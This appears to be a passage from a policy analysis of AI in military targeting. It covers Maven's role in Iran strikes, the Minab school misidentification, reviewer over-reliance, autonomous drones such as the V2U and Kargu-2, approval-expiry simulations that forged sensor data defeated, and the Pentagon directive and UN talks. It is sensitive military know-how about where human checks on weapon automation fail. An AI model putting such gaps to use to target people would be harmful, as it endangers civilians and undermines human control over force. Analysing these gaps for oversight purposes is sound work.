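The main American program is the Maven Smart System, whose principal contractor is the data company Palantir. The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson described it to Democracy Now! as something like "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots show what is at each place and whether it is friendly or hostile. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

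The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, confirmed that his forces used advanced AI to process large amounts of data but said humans made the final decisions. It reports that the military also used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times as many as would have been possible without it. Manson cautions that AI was not solely responsible for that total. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

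Reviewers could have spent longer on each target than 86 seconds, the average interval for a thousand targets in a day, because planners probably prepared much of the first day's list well in advance and many people could work at once. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, which about 42 people could complete in one 12-hour shift. It is unknown whether anyone did such a review. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven's exact role is unclear.

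The strike on the school in Minab on the first day is the best-documented failure. Erfan reports that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, so this was not a drone strike. The fullest account of the Pentagon investigators' findings comes from American officials quoted in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that summarises American reporting.

The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for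 the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

If this account is right, people, not the software, put the target in the database, and other people took the absence of a warning as evidence that the entry was sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission: failing to act because the machine has not raised an alarm. The West Point study could not measure such errors because it tested only whether people followed wrong advice. The account is hard to check because the Pentagon has not released its review. In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

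### Using software to find reasons not to fire

The Minab strike is also a good argument for better software, including checks that do not require a machine to judge who deserves to be attacked. If someone had connected the two systems, a program could have compared the old entry with newer pictures and the analyst's 2019 note. It could also have blocked the recommendation until a person confirmed what the building was.

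Similar software could help drone crews. A program that looked only for people entering the danger area might have detected the child everyone missed in Kabul, because it would not get tired or absorbed in following the car. Software could also list what a target's file lacks, such as a recent photograph or any source other than the target's phone.

False alarms from a program like this do much less harm than false targets. Suppose 10 of 100 planned strikes would endanger a civilian nobody has noticed. A detector that catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others would stop eight dangerous strikes and delay 18 safe ones. A few minutes' delay does little harm if troops are not in danger. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so crews may be fairly receptive to a warning.

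Crews may take the lack of an alert to mean that no bystanders are present. If a crew would notice 90% of bystanders by itself and the detector independently catches 80%, together they miss 2%. But if the crew stops looking and relies on the detector, they miss 20%, twice as many as the crew would have missed alone. The screen should therefore show what the program has not checked, and somebody should still have the job of looking for bystanders.

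### What makes approval more than a formality

Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence, and commanders can provide it by adding staff or limiting the number of recommendations. It would be better to require specific work than only a minimum review time, which a reviewer can simply wait out. That work could include opening the original video or report, checking its date and recording the strongest evidence against the target. Shifts also need to be short enough to keep reviewers alert. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* describes an experiment in which people tried to spot undersea threats with a machine's help. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

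Holbrook and colleagues sensibly suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice. But their own participants had already committed to an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, yet they seldom followed wrong advice on the easier questions, where they could check the aircraft against a guide. Giving reviewers an independent source to check against may therefore matter more than making them answer first.

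For a drone strike, the reviewer might watch the video without the software's labels, or ask an analyst who has not seen the score to describe the person. If no independent evidence exists, the reviewer should be able to answer "not enough information" rather than choose between approving the target and declaring the person innocent. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders can also cause misplaced trust by directing staff to accept a program's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. Even a careful reviewer can do little about this if refusing means breaking the rules.

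Forces should also record each refusal, the reasons for it, and what investigators later learned about the target. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers refuse only 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A higher refusal rate is not necessarily better, since someone who refused 10% at random would also catch only a tenth of the errors.

The best way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to include known mistakes in what they review. Airport security managers insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military could use old target files that turned out to be wrong in training, and measure how many its reviewers catch. No armed force appears to publish such a figure, or even how often its staff refuse a program's recommendations.

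## Approval given before launch: small drones and autonomous weapons

A person still decides whether to attack a target that software recommends, but with small drones and autonomous weapons, the last human decision may come before the drone takes off, and sometimes before anyone has found the target. Whoever makes that decision has to predict what the drone will encounter when it arrives.

### One pilot and a few minutes

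A single FPV pilot may have to do most of the work of a Reaper's crew, analysts and headquarters in the few minutes before the drone's battery runs out. No public Ukrainian or Russian order seems to set out who must approve such a strike, so the evidence on approval comes mainly from reports of individual attacks.

In the Ukrainian strike at a tree line, the unit's commander gave his order before the attacking drone took off, but he was approving one target that his unit had already seen. A commander does much the same in a Reaper strike, but with far more people to advise him.

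A pilot can also launch a drone to search a road with no particular target in mind. The commander can then approve only a type of target in a certain place, such as military vehicles on that road. The pilot decides which vehicles fit, so the duty to verify the target falls mainly on the pilot.

Suppose the drone can fly for 15 minutes and needs five to reach the road. If the commander takes three minutes to answer each radio call, the pilot can ask about three vehicles at most. A second opinion takes only seconds if somebody else is watching the same video. Ukrainian pilots usually work with a navigator, so requiring both to agree on what the target is would add very little time. It would also address the risk of a lone soldier finding and hitting something that nobody else has looked at.

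The FPV pilot's one advantage over a distant headquarters is a close view of the target until the last moment. A pilot who sees a child beside a targeted truck can steer away and lose only a cheap drone.

### When the radio link fails

Jamming takes that advantage away. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits where they can fly. Others carry software that finishes the attack after the pilot has marked the target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could chase a selected target after losing their link, although operators mostly flew them until the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

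A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A Reaper crew could use that time to steer a missile away from a passer-by, but the pilot of a jammed drone cannot intervene. Still, a person chose the target vehicle and saw it less than half a minute before impact, so there is little time for the situation to change.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, relied more on software. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with its camera. Such software is fairly safe to rely on at a military airfield, because there are few bystanders and a bomber is hard to confuse with anything civilian.

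Other weapons can operate without anyone controlling them after launch. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no radio link. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a similar Ukrainian attack in 2024, when ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in an attack of this kind. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that AI had identified the targets within a selected area.

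Such attacks still seem to be rare. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that forces have used drones that strike independently, but only in a few cases.

Investigators often cannot tell from the drone itself whether a person approved an attack, so they have little evidence without a record of who approved what, and when. The American Altius can carry out an entire mission alone, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2, without a data link, against retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

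### From a particular target to a type of target

A commander who cannot count on the radio has to put more into the order before launch.

| What the commander approves | Example | What the drone decides |
|---|---|---|
| One target | The truck parked at this tree line | How to reach it |
| A particular group | The eight tanks in this field | Which of the eight to attack |
| A type of target, with an area and a time limit | Any tank in this district until 14:45 | What counts as a tank, and which to attack |

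American policy places the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons between the second and third rows. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon that may attack any tank it finds is autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the current version (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

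How well the third kind of order works depends on what else is in the area. Suppose software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a stretch of front with 10 tanks and 10 other vehicles, 99% of the vehicles it picks will be tanks. If the commander extends the area to include a town with 500 other vehicles, the figure falls to about 65% with the same software.

Air-defence radars are much easier to specify as targets than people are, because few civilian objects give off similar signals. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without an operator's help since the early 1990s. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

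Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were closing in, so he approved fire. His men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have flagged a contradiction in the reports, but he still wants a person to make the decision. His own mistake complicates that view, since he was experienced and had several sources. But he learned of it at once from a panicked radio call, which a drone with no communications link cannot receive.

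### The tanks that scatter

An approval can go out of date after launch. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

Suppose eight tanks are in an open field and the commander has checked that no civilians are nearby. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km away after 20 minutes, before the swarm has taken off. It could then be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²). If the brigade had launched after five minutes, the area would have been about 20 square kilometres.

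The commander's judgement that the eight tanks are lawful targets still holds wherever they go, but nobody knows where they are. The estimate of harm to bystanders was made for an empty field, so it does not apply to a tank that has parked between two houses. The drones may also be unable to tell these tanks from others. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a drone searching for "a tank" might find one of the commander's own.

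If the drones attack any tank they find, an approval for a particular group becomes an approval for a type of target. Just Security says this would arguably break the link to the commander's original judgement, even if the drones stayed within the area the commander had set. It also says it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended to either stop or get further input from an operator. A drone whose link is jammed cannot contact its operator, so it should stop. The commander could avoid this problem by approving "any tank within 10 km" before launch, but in American practice the weapon would normally need senior approval as an autonomous weapon first.

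A better order would state what the drones must find when they arrive. For example, it could tell them to attack only if at least six tanks are within 300 metres of where the scout drone detected them, and otherwise to come down in an empty field. The brigade would lose some chances to destroy tanks. It could recover many of those chances by keeping the scout drone overhead while the swarm is in flight, so that the commander can update or cancel the order before the link fails.

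### How long an approval should last

Software can also enforce an expiry time. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, using a computer simulation in which two drones and a ground vehicle guarded a stretch of coast and an unknown drone flew in from the sea. Once radar, radio and camera evidence all indicated that it was a threat, the system needed a supervisor's approval before sending one of the drones to intercept it. A script stood in for the supervisor and gave approval after a set delay.

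| Delay before approval | Missions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| 5 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 10 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 20 seconds | 0 of 20 |

The intruder crossed the camera's view in about 8.5 seconds, and each sighting was valid for 10 seconds. The last sighting therefore expired about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation, so an approval that came after 20 seconds had no valid sighting to support it.

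The result shows that software can refuse a late approval instead of acting on an old picture, but it is not evidence about combat. No human took part, the target was a drone, and the researchers chose the settings that produced the cutoff. They tested no delay between 10 and 20 seconds, and a camera that could turn to follow the intruder would have kept the evidence valid for longer.

Borghoff and colleagues recommend taking the expected decision time into account when setting how long evidence stays valid. For an attack that might kill people, the limit should instead depend on how quickly the facts change, and a commander who needs longer to decide should get a new look at the target.

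Some of the facts behind an approval stay true much longer than others. A fuel depot will probably be in the same place next month, but the street beside it may fill with people in minutes. If people enter the danger area at random, about once every half hour on average, the chance that someone has arrived since the last check is 6% after two minutes and 49% after 20 minutes. A single expiry time for the whole approval would either end it while the depot's location is still reliable or keep it valid after the check for people is out of date.

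In the simulation, the system also started a new 10-second window for a confirmed threat even if the camera evidence was already about two seconds old. Staff make the same mistake when they put today's date on a summary of last week's video. An approval also stayed valid for 15 seconds and could trigger more than one mission. In an early version, both drones were therefore sent after the same intruder and collided. An order for a swarm should specify how many attacks it permits.

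A valid approval also does not protect against false evidence. The researchers fed the system forged sensor readings in ten runs. Each time, it confirmed a threat that did not exist, and the mission went ahead because the scripted supervisor approved it. In another ten runs, the supervisor refused and no mission followed.

### The Zaporizhzhia attack

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the attack in an opinion article that links to a New York Times report. The drone looked like a small model aeroplane, and its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it was flying without a link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

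The operators could have known a good deal before launch. A petrol station normally serves civilians, so they needed information that this one was a military objective, and the article mentions none. They could have expected people to be nearby, and a map or satellite picture would have shown the surrounding buildings. They must have known that propane explodes. They also knew, or should have known, that nobody could call off the attack once the drone was on its own.

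The operators had no way to check for bystanders when the drone arrived, so they should have assumed that some would be there. They could not have known that these three people would be sheltering in that spot, or that the drone would fail to get past that building, but an attacker can foresee that somebody might die without knowing who.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that law based on individual intent cannot deal with this. The argument is stronger for a drone that roams a district looking for anything resembling a fuel tank. If the operators sent this drone to a particular petrol station, their decision was much more like firing a missile at fixed coordinates. A missile crew also can't see who is near the target at the moment of impact, and the law still requires the crew to verify the target and estimate the harm before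 firing. On the facts published so far, the deaths seem to have resulted at least as much from poor precautions and unreliable steering as from a machine choosing its own target.

The article is more convincing about criminal trials. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander whose weapon kills people in an unforeseen way is unlikely to face prosecution. Others reply that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand. Both can be true, since a state may break the law on precautions even when no individual can be proved to have committed a crime.

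Jamming makes such cases harder to investigate, because the operators receive no video and may never learn what the drone hit. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could at least examine the drone. After an attack deep behind enemy lines, the attacker may have nothing to examine, and so no way to learn that its software makes mistakes.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack or stay in control of the weapon after launch.

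The phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, those circumstances include what the weapon does, where it operates, how it might fail and how much time there is.

"Reasonable certainty" has the same advantage and weakness. A commander who approves attacks on radars in an empty desert for the next half hour has made a real judgement about what the weapon will hit, while one who approves attacks on "armed men" in a village has decided almost nothing about who will die. The directive's wording does not clearly separate these two cases.

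The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before troops use them. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

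Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive weapons that attack incoming missiles, aircraft or vehicles under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Reviewers approve a weapon for a kind of use, so somebody must still approve the actual attack.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security interprets the policy to mean that American forces are not currently authorised to use fully autonomous weapons for offensive attacks. It knows of no report that they have done so, but the Pentagon has not said this directly.

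On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable AI systems that people can monitor and correct. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

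Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and reduce the human role, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter that month, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks and asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops. He also warned that enemies might trigger accidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly.

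There are good reasons to revise the text. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a commander must define a target group, which would help in the case of the scattered tanks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a drone could count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, even if the operator merely accepted a program's suggestion.

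### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a text on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires human judgement and control. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk, and requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Commanders need this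 understanding before launch because they cannot responsibly approve an attack if they have no idea what the weapon will do.

The text is a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It wanted the convention's members to negotiate a treaty based on what was left. Britain and China welcomed the text and called for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

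The members met in Geneva that November, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for an advocacy group that wants such rules, describes the last hours of the talks. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and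 governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

Supporters of a treaty argue that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Russia replies that existing law covers these weapons, and says it has heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. It adds that such weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The United States prefers voluntary rules.

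Russia is right that existing law applies, and no new treaty is needed to judge whether the operators in Zaporizhzhia took proper precautions. But if each state decides for itself what human control means, a state can treat "any vehicle in this district until dark" as a sufficient decision by a commander. A treaty could rule that out by limiting how large an area an approval may cover and how long it may last, or by banning approvals for whole types of people.

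Løvold concludes that states wanting such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. A treaty agreed that way could be much stricter but would bind only the states that joined it.
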